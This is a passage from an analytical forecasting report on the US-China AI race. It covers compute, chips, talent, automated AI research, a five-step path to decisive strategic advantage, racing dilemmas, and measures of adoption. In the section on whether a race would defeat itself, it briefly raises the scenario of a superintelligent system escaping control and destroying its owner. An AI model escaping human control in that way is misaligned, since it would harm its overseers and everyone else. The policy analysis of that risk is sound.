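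Counting chips by who uses them would matter most for training, but nobody has published a reliable count. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented chips to Chinese developers, and counts by location or ownership don't attribute those chips to China. If, for illustration, Chinese firms rented a third of the 10% of compute outside the United States and China, their usable share would rise from 15% to about 18%. Smuggled chips are harder to count because neither buyer nor seller reports them.

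Delayed releases are indirect evidence that rented compute matters. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Zhipu AI postponed models after losing access to advanced chips and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. DeepSeek may be less affected because it is adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

Spending changes before the stock of compute does, so the ten-to-one American lead in data-centre spending in 2025 did not give American firms ten times as much compute. If a country with 75 units of compute added another 75 while its rival added 7.5 to its 15, the ratio between them would rise only from 5 to 6.7. Private investment is an even rougher guide. Stanford's report puts American private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion, more than 20 times what China disclosed. According to Business Today, the report warns that this probably understates Chinese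 spending, much of which passes through state-backed funds.

A large compute advantage can produce a fairly short lead. If the compute behind the best models grew fourfold every year, a country with a fifth as much would be 14 months behind, other things being equal. China's lag has usually been shorter, probably because efficient methods, distillation and rented chips make up part of the shortage. Chinese laboratories may also devote a larger share of their compute to developing models and less to serving customers.

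Liang Wenfeng's reported comparison of American and Chinese models shows that the shortage limits active parameters, the ones a model uses at each step. The computing needed to produce a given amount of text rises roughly in line with active parameters, so a model with 800 billion, his figure for the largest American ones, needs about 20 times as much as one with 40 billion. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced two months after his reported remarks, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to scaling01, but a model of this kind typically uses only a small part of them at each step.

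### How many chips China can make

Rhodium Group expects China to make enough processors for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Huawei Ascend chips in 2027. In the low case, Huawei and SMIC devote a quarter of their advanced production capacity to AI, and few of the processors work. In the high case, they devote half of that capacity to AI, and half of the processors work. If total capacity is the same in both cases, the larger allocation doubles output, and the higher share of working processors multiplies it by about another two and a half. That would mean only about one processor in five works in the low case.

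Shortages of high-bandwidth memory could keep the number of finished chips below either figure. For comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, has more than eleven times as much capacity on its newer processes as Huawei and SMIC have on theirs.

Chip counts also don't reflect quality. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the work. If all 6 million Chinese chips were 950DTs, they would equal about 240,000 to 340,000 Rubins. But the speed at which a model runs often depends more on how fast memory can supply data to the processor, and a Rubin's memory is only about five times as fast. By that measure, the same 6 million chips would equal more than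 a million Rubins. Forecasters should look at both measures and treat them as upper limits, since real programs rarely reach a chip's advertised speed.

### Where researchers go

Stories about famous researchers returning to China are a poor measure of migration. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both returned from the United States. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, a loss of about 2% a year. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so a change in visa policy or in how welcome these researchers feel could do the United States great harm.

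Qian also reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. She argues that Americans exaggerate China's advantages, and these figures support her case on migration. They are weaker evidence about researchers who train in China and never leave. DeepSeek's success with a small staff also suggests that headcount is a weak measure of what a laboratory can do. A better warning sign for the United States would be a fall in new Chinese graduates arriving, which a study of people already there in 2019 cannot detect.

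### Why patents and papers predict little

According to Business Today, China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. The United States received 12.1%, down from 42.8% in 2015. China also published 17.8% of AI papers, compared with 7.6% for the United States. But no Chinese model has topped Epoch's index, so these shares do not predict which country will build the best models.

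Patents cover any new use of AI, from factory cameras to shopping apps, and few of these help anyone train a frontier model. Companies and universities also file more patents when governments reward them for it. Patents may still help identify a general-purpose technology, as Ding suggests, because they can show that its uses are widespread even if they don't show who makes the best version. The most valuable methods may never appear in patents or papers, since a patent requires publication and leading laboratories keep their best training methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1.

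Counting the most-cited papers is more informative because it measures influence instead of volume. The United States had 46 of the top 100 in 2024 and China had 41, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. The narrower gap suggests that China's research has become stronger, which could matter by 2036. But a laboratory still needs compute to turn a published idea into a frontier model. Counts of finished models measure the lead at the frontier a little more directly. Stanford counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, figures that Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) also reports. However, a country could build most of the world's notable models without having the best one.

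## Judging whether an AI lead could sustain itself

The United States leads China in AI models by months, and past cases suggest that a rival would match a lead in models alone within about four years. Those cases would be a poor guide if AI could do the research that produces better AI, because the leading country's models would then help build their successors, and a small lead might grow.

### The argument in five steps

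The full argument is a chain, and each step depends on the ones before it.

1. **Automated research.** AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, so progress no longer depends on human researchers.
2. **A widening gap.** The country with the better systems improves them faster, and its rival falls further behind.
3. **Military conversion.** The leader uses its systems to design, build and operate weapons that its rival cannot match.
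4. **Neutralised nuclear deterrents.** The leader can destroy or block its rival's nuclear weapons, so it no longer has to fear retaliation.
5. **Lasting dominance.** The leader stops all other advanced AI programmes, by threat or by force, and nobody can challenge it again.

The last two steps would amount to a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination", which is far more than Q3 requires.

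Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. He expects the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, partly because robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In his account, the United States would then offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies may be able to turn a temporary lead into a durable one, and hopes for an "eternal 1991".

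Anthropic, his company, makes a narrower case in *2028* (2026). It argues that compute makes experiments possible, experiments reveal better algorithms, and AI models increasingly do this research themselves, so an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would then extend to chips, biotechnology and advanced materials. It doesn't claim that AI will neutralise nuclear forces, and it says the competition has no finish line.

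The larger American lead that Anthropic describes also depends on government action, so it would not be sustaining itself. In Anthropic's second scenario, Washington fails to tighten export controls or stop distillation, and Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends, and in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

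### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The people who build AI say that it makes them much more productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main figures. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, people estimated a gain of roughly four times. Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, found that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

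Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress itself. Engineers who write eight times as much code don't necessarily have eight times as many good ideas, and they may still have to wait for compute to test them. The models' abilities are also uneven. They generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

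Cunningham and colleagues ask when this help would be enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs when the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- **The return to research,** which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Both it and research effort roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1.
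- **The effect of better AI on research,** or how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI,** which they put at about 6.5. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

For the process to keep itself going, each point gained must eventually produce at least one more, so the second quantity has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each point produces about 0.6 of a point, which produces about a third of a point, and so on until the effect dies out. The total gain, including the original point, is about 2.4 points.

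This result is sensitive to uncertain growth estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and if the other figures stay the same, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But the threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues stress these uncertainties, and they think the 9% has been rising.

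### What could slow the feedback

Even if AI passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last, because automated researchers would still need inputs that don't improve as quickly. The most important is probably compute for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. High-quality data and human judgement about which experiments are worth running could also be bottlenecks.

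AI may also improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that each take half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by 90%. The total falls to 55% of its original level. Further work on that stage could never bring the total below 50%, so progress would stall until AI could improve the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", with the largest gains where results are easy to check.

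A shortage of compute would slow research in both countries, but it would slow China's more, since American companies start with far more compute. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Physical bottlenecks are therefore a good argument against an explosion in AI capabilities, but a weaker one against a growing American lead.

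The time needed to build a new model also limits how fast gains can grow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder and calls the result a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. If the number is above one, gains grow from one generation of models to the next. But if it were 1.5 and each generation took six months, the effect of an early gain could double no faster than about every ten months, however much a country spent on research.

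### Why faster progress need not widen the gap

The first two steps of the chain are easy to confuse. AI could greatly speed up its own development while one country's lead over another shrank, because improvements spread between the two countries.

Burtsev's model covers several research groups that learn from one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of progress in one country eventually produces another 0.7 units there and 0.4 units in the other, after allowing for the rising difficulty of research. Neither country could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.7 is less than one, but they could together, because when both gain a unit, each then gains another 1.1. If only one country gains a unit, it gains a further 0.7 while its rival gains 0.4, so its one-unit advantage produces a new advantage of only 0.3. Both countries can therefore accelerate while the gap between them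 closes.

China can benefit from American progress through published research and distillation. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories also use American models for their own AI research, which would give them some of the benefit of automation directly. Theft could close the gap at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies generally reach the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would stop a determined attempt at theft by a powerful state. They doubt that companies could reach the fourth or fifth level within months.

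If research depended on running millions of copies of an automated researcher, stealing the model would not let China fully catch up, because it would have less compute and could run fewer copies. Copying a rival's technology therefore works better against a lead in algorithms than against a lead in compute.

### A simple model of the lead

A forecaster can model this contest by multiplying the lead in months by (1 + feedback − copying) each year. Feedback is the proportion by which automated research would lengthen the lead in a year, and copying is the proportion by which the follower's learning would shorten it. The values below are illustrative, and the lead starts at six months.

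| Feedback | Copying | Yearly multiplier | Lead after five years (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 14.9 |

Small differences in the inputs decide whether the lead fades or more than doubles. Anthropic's scenario needs much larger values. Feedback would have to exceed copying by 0.41 for a six-month lead to grow to 12 months within two years, and by 1.0 for it to reach 24 months in that time.

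The rule fails when the multiplier is large. With feedback of 1.0 and copying of 0.3, it gives a lead of 85 months after five years. The most possible is 66, because China's lag would grow by only 12 months a year even if it made no progress. Anthropic's upper figure is also demanding. For the lag to grow from six months to 24 in two years, China would have to make only as much progress in that time as American developers had made in six months.

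Months can also be a misleading unit if progress accelerates. At the recent pace, a six-month lead equals about 7 points on Epoch's index. If automated research quadrupled that pace, a 3.5-month lead would equal about 16 points. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on each month of lead representing more progress, even if the lead doesn't get longer. Forecasters should therefore record the gap in both months and points.

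### Which observations would reveal the real values

So far, the record does not show the US lead compounding. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, China's lag was shorter than its average since 2023. In an earlier pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues also quote, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It is too early to call that prediction wrong, but it implies that China should by now be falling out of reach, and China is still close behind.

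A change in the lag shows only the difference between feedback and copying. If the lag grew 20% in a year, from 6 months to 7.2, the difference would be 0.2, but feedback and copying could be 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.2 and zero. To separate them, forecasters need something that changes only one. Better defences against distillation should reduce copying, so a longer lag afterwards would suggest how large the copying effect had been, although the new limits on rented compute make that test harder to interpret.

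AI companies hold most of the evidence on feedback. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ideally, companies would randomly assign teams different amounts of AI help and compare the results. An easier method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, automating their work would also achieve little.

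Rising benchmark scores are poor evidence that an AI lead can sustain itself, since extra spending raises them too. Burtsev shows that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplifying progress can start too slowly to notice. Better signs would be progress that accelerated while staff and compute grew no faster than before, and shorter intervals between model generations.

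### From better models to military power

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in capability. If improvement were gradual, other countries could build their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the leader was ready.

Anthropic says that a government could put a new AI capability for targeting, drone swarms or finding software flaws into the field within weeks. This is plausible for software. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Drones and missiles take longer because someone has to manufacture them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that military strength depends largely on having large numbers of important weapons, and that robotics has progressed slowly. Ding and Dafoe's history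 of electricity also suggests that armed forces would need years to reorganise around AI.

The acceleration might also be too narrow to matter militarily. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, but improve much less at tasks that need data from the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback can continue in that case, because it depends only on the skills that AI research uses. A country might then be far ahead on benchmarks but only slightly ahead in useful weapons. We also don't know how large a lead has to be to matter militarily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but not one whose systems were only slightly worse.

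### Whether AI could neutralise nuclear forces

A rival's nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for the leader to overcome. The leader would have to find missile submarines and mobile launchers, disable the systems that command them, or intercept whatever the rival launched, and it would have to do so almost perfectly. If the rival had 200 warheads and the leader had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that none got through would be only 13%. To raise that to 90%, the leader would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each warhead. It also could not rehearse the attack against the real target.

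The rival would also adapt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that such attacks could be defeated by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI might make some nuclear forces easier to protect. Others reply that people trying to predict what superintelligence could do to a deterrent are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a reason for uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the fourth step would succeed.

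If it succeeded, the leader would still have to use its advantage, which the United States largely failed to do with its atomic monopoly. The leader would also have to stay stable. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to dominate other countries would give its controllers enormous power at home.

All five steps together are less likely than any one of them. If each step had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 3%. At 80% each, it would be 33%, so people who are fairly confident about every step can reasonably reach a very different forecast. For Q3, the first four steps are enough. A forecaster who gave each of the first three a 50% chance by 2036, and the fourth 10%, would put the chance of all four at about 1%. That is too low to justify abandoning the starting estimate of 11% to 21% for one side forcing the other to yield. A demonstrated ability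 to track submarines continuously would be a good reason to reconsider.

### Whether a race would defeat itself

Some critics accept the chain, at least for the sake of argument, and conclude that it is a reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman describe three dangers, each of which a country would have to survive in order to win:

- **War.** If superintelligence would make a country helpless, its government has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the rival's project first. It might hold back if it didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. But the case for racing assumes that governments understand the danger, a project this large would be hard to hide, and a rival that thinks it can win must be close behind.
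- **Loss of control.** A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. The rapid leap that a decisive advantage requires would leave the least time to make the system safe.
- **Concentrated power.** An American government that built such a system quickly and in secret could destroy the democracy that it meant to defend.

Supporters of racing usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Critics think it is a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The first two rows below show payoffs used by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the third shows an illustrative trust dilemma. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

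| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Same, with a more dangerous race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Racing is still the best choice in the second row, where the race is more dangerous for both sides, because it gives 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The best choice changes only in the third row, where racing alone is also worse than mutual restraint because the winner might start a war or lose control of its own system. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if p is above 50%.

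The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous winning would be. Anthropic argues that a large lead makes caution easier, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. That is a serious reply to the safety concern, but a large lead would also give China the strongest motive to interfere.

Restraint is difficult too, because each country has to know what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, because companies build their most advanced models as commercial products, in the same data centres that serve their customers.

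In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against racing because AI leads vanish within months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed makes a lasting sacrifice for a temporary gain. His main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps are a poor measure of a lead, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure, since leads measured in months have also been short.

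Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest if a lead would be decisive, and Abiri's is strongest if a lead would quickly disappear. Neither argument fully covers a lead of a year or two that brings real but limited benefits, which is close to what Anthropic wants. Forecasters also can't assume that governments will avoid a race because it would be self-defeating. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but they quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese leaders take such statements as proof that the United States won't hold back, they have a reason to start racing even if they would have preferred restraint.

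## Measuring the use of AI in economies and armed forces

Even a growing lead in AI models would bring a country little wealth or military strength until its companies and armed forces used them. In two of Ding's historical cases, the country that used a technology more widely gained more than the one that led the new industries. Forecasters therefore need to know which country uses AI more, but published figures disagree on whether Chinese organisations and people use it more than American ones, about as much, or little more than half as much.

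### What a measure of adoption has to capture

A good measure would cover how many people use AI, how much of their work they do with it, which tasks they use it for, and how it affects output. A forecaster can roughly estimate the gain in output by multiplying the share of workers who use AI, the share of their hours spent on tasks they use it for, and the share of time it saves on those tasks.

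Suppose 60% of workers in one country use AI for 5% of their hours, while 30% of workers in another use it for 20% of theirs. If AI saves a fifth of the time on those tasks in both countries, the first saves 0.6% of all working hours and the second saves 1.2%, twice as much with half the share of users. But output rises only if companies find something useful to do with the hours they save.

Most international comparisons measure only the share of people who use AI. Microsoft, which publishes one of them, cautions that a high share doesn't show that a country is becoming more productive, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). Microsoft also surveyed 20,000 workers who use AI in ten countries. The effect they noticed from AI was more than twice as strongly linked to company culture, management support and similar factors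 as to their own attitudes and behaviour.

### Why the surveys disagree

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington research centre, collects three comparisons that give different answers.

| Survey | Whom it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations that use generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents in Greater China and North America who use AI | 56% | 57% |
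| Microsoft, November 2025 | People of working age who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

SAS's figures are the least informative about how much people use AI, because an organisation can count as a user whether one employee uses it or all of them do. American organisations were also slightly ahead in the share that had "fully implemented" it.

CSIS cites McKinsey figures showing that 25% of respondents in Greater China and 15% in North America regularly used AI for work, while 31% and 42% used it both for work and privately. The two shares add up to 56% for Greater China and 57% for North America, so the first pair almost certainly counts only people who used AI for work but not privately. If so, work use was about equal in the two regions, and the ten-point gap in the first pair does not show a Chinese lead.

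In Microsoft's figures, 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese people. But China had more users because its working-age population is much larger. CSIS's calculation implies totals of about 977 million people of working age in China and 220 million in the United States, which works out to 150.4 million Chinese users and 57.9 million American users.

China would have more users at any usage rate above about 6%, so the number of users mostly reflects its population. Q2 is about output per worker, so the usage rate is the better measure. The number of users matters more to a company that earns money or collects data from each user.

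### How many people in China use AI

Microsoft has since raised its figure for the United States to 31.3% for the first quarter of 2026, in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It raised the figure again to 33.0% for the second quarter, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. Its first-quarter figure for China was 16.4%, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*. That would be about 160 million people.

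China's official internet statistics agency, CNNIC, counts about four times as many. It put the number at 602 million at the end of 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). By June 2026 it was above 700 million, or more than half the population. The two sources also disagree about growth. The share CNNIC reports rose by 25 points during 2025, while the share Microsoft reports rose by one point between mid-2025 and early 2026.

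Microsoft's method of measuring AI use probably misses many Chinese users. It starts with visits to AI sites from Windows computers (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). If 30% of a country's Windows users visit such sites and half the population has a computer, the method counts 15% of the population as AI users on computers. If phones carry as much internet traffic as computers, it adds another 15% for phones and subtracts about 2% for people who use both, which gives about 28%. This assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their internet use. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to check and that their data for parts of China are limited. The measure also leaves out AI features inside other software (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*,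 2026).

CNNIC's total is also an estimate (Wang 2026, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*), and it is a poor measure of how much people use AI. *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (Global Times) reports that about 76% of users ask AI questions, but only 32.5% use it for work summaries, minutes or slides.

China's official percentage also needs adjusting for age before anyone compares it with an American one. China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter, compares China's 42.8% with 54.6% for the United States. CNNIC divides by the whole population, including small children and pensioners, while the American figure appears to come from a survey of adults under 65. If 90% of China's 602 million users were of working age, an assumption made only for illustration, they would be about 55% of that age group, and the American lead would disappear. The true Chinese rate is probably far above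 Microsoft's estimate, and the two countries may be close to level.

### What companies report

The official US survey is more reliable, because it regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% did. In November 2025 the bureau widened its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, so comparing figures from before and after the change would overstate growth.

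Even within one country, the measured rate of AI use depends on what is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that uses this survey, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers said in surveys that they used generative AI for their jobs. Large firms account for much of the difference between the first two figures. If nine firms with ten employees each don't use AI and one firm with 90 does, 10% of firms use it but half of all workers have an employer that does. Use is also fairly shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms with AI apply it in three or fewer functions.

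Firms' plans to use AI predict their short-term use reasonably well. In early 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate in June was close to that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). More than 20% later expected to use it in the first half of 2026, which was slightly too high, judging by figures up to May.

Chinese figures for companies are harder to interpret. More than 30% of larger manufacturers used AI in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). But China Innovation Watch cites data from the research firm IDC, which China's planning agency also uses, that show industrial use rising from 9.6% to 47.5% in 2025. Since the later figure is lower, the two must be based on different definitions. The closest American figure, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees, covers all industries, so it can't show which country's manufacturers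 are ahead.

### Robots, cloud services and productivity

China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700, according to CSIS. China therefore had more than five times as many robots, but it also has 4.4 times as many people of working age, so its lead per working-age person is only about 16%. The lead could be smaller per factory worker, since a larger share of China's workforce is in manufacturing. Robot counts are reliable because a robot is easy to define, but many of the robots counted repeat a programmed movement and use no AI.

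The United States has an advantage in cloud services, which let a company try a new model as soon as its provider offers it, without buying chips. CSIS says cloud use is wider in America and that China's relatively low rate makes it harder to upgrade systems there. It also notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market, but that figure measures who sells cloud services, not who uses them. Cloud figures may also miss Chinese companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. American companies use Chinese models too, as Airbnb does for customer service, so forecasters should count AI use in the country where the work happens, whoever made the model.

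Productivity is the measure closest to Q2, but the hardest to attribute to AI. China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that output per worker grew by 4.9% in 2024, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American output per hour grew by nearly 3%. Most of today's AI use came later, so these numbers are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of AI's effect. Building data centres can also raise national growth, even if nobody yet uses them productively. CSIS calculates that without information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

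A better test would compare industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, before and after adoption. Software will probably show an effect first. According to Microsoft, which owns the code-sharing site GitHub, developers worldwide uploaded 78% more code changes to the site in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But uploads don't measure output, because a program that nobody uses adds nothing to it.

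### Progress toward China's "AI+" targets

China's State Council aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. How close China is to these targets depends on how a forecaster defines penetration.

If owning a smartphone counts, China probably passed 70% before it set the target. If the measure is the share of larger manufacturers that use AI, that share would have to more than double in the 18 months to the end of 2027. If it is the share of the population using generative AI, as counted by CNNIC, China needs almost 20 more percentage points in that time. It gained at least seven in the first half of 2026, so it is roughly on pace. But 70% of the population would be nearly nine tenths of the internet users China had at the end of 2025, and adoption usually slows as fewer non-users remain.

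No published figure covers AI agents separately, although they are the more ambitious part of the target. Forecasters should choose a published series now, such as CNNIC's figure for the share of the population using AI, and ignore any later announcement that uses another definition.

### Armed forces

Military budgets are a poor measure of the use of AI, because much of the spending is inside larger programmes, such as missiles or command systems, and China publishes no detailed breakdown. Announcements are little better. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had received only hundreds, according to press reports. China showed new uncrewed aircraft, submarines and vehicles at its parade in September 2025. The parade proved that China could build them, but not how many its units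 had or how well they could use them.

Four measures would be more informative:

- the number of AI systems in ordinary combat units, leaving out prototypes
- the share of units that have trained with them
- results in exercises against an opponent who jams signals and feeds the systems false data
- the time from a model's release to its use by a unit.

Delays in approving and installing models can cancel out a lead in developing them. Suppose that American models are six months ahead, but American forces take 24 months to approve and install a new one while Chinese forces take 12. Chinese units would then have models six months more advanced than those in American units. Procurement can take much longer than this. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office put the average time for a major weapons programme to deliver its first capability at almost 12 years. Software can move faster.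 The Pentagon opened a chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and within months reported more than a million users out of about three million personnel. But even use on this scale adds little to combat strength if people are using the chatbot to draft memos.

The best evidence for an American lead comes from units that have used AI in exercises and combat. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study, found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the targeting work of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. The corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors. The comparison covers only one headquarters, and the exercises could not show how the system would perform against Chinese jamming. American forces also used AI to help identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. China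 has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no comparable combat record.

The most useful recent evidence on China is about purchasing. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), CSET examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many young private companies among the suppliers. This suggests that China's armed forces can draw on civilian industry, an ability that Ding and Dafoe considered the main advantage in adopting a general-purpose technology. But a contract is only the start of adoption, and China doesn't publish its most secret contracts. An earlier CSET study of Chinese military journals found that writers worried about poor data, weak networks and whether commanders could trust AI.

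Neither the contract data nor Kahl and Mitre's doubts about America's position in military AI measure what units can do. The United States is probably ahead in proven use, at odds of perhaps two to one. The odds should not be higher, because the United States publishes far more about its forces, which may explain part of its apparent lead.

### A scoring procedure

A forecaster can combine the economic indicators in four steps.

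1. For each indicator, record the latest figure for both countries, its date and its definition. If the definitions differ too much to convert, mark the indicator as missing.
2. Score it +1 if the United States leads, −1 if China leads, and 0 if the difference is less than a tenth.
3. Give it a weight from 1 to 3, according to how closely it measures productive use of AI.
4. Add up the weighted scores, then work out how far the missing indicators could move the total in either direction.

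The weights below are illustrative.

| Indicator | Reading | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people using AI | United States ahead, though perhaps only slightly | +1 | 1 |
| Robots per working-age person | China ahead by about 16% | −1 | 1 |
| Cloud use | United States ahead | +1 | 1 |
| Use within companies | No comparable figures | Missing | 2 |
| Productivity gains from AI | No comparable figures | Missing | 3 |

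The total is +1, a slight American lead. But the missing indicators could move it anywhere between −4 and +6, so the available data cannot show which economy uses AI better. Scoring missing indicators as zero would hide this uncertainty.

Military adoption needs its own score, using the four measures for armed forces, because a combined score could hide weakness in combat units behind strength in factories. Another common error is counting the same evidence twice, such as by scoring both CNNIC's number of users and its percentage. Forecasters should also set the weights before looking up the figures, because giving robots a weight of 2 would be enough to turn this small American lead into a tie.

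## Measuring economic resilience

A country can keep using AI well only while it has chips, minerals, electricity and money. Neither the United States nor China has yet been completely cut off from any of these, so forecasters have to measure economic resilience with a stress test like the ones bank regulators run, in which they assume a severe shock and calculate the damage. Three cases cover the main dangers: a supply cut, a financial downturn and a long conflict over Taiwan. Forecasters need to estimate the likelihood of each case separately.

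### Estimating the loss from a supply cut

A rough estimate of the damage from a supply cut needs only three figures:

lost input = dependence × (replacement time − stock cover)

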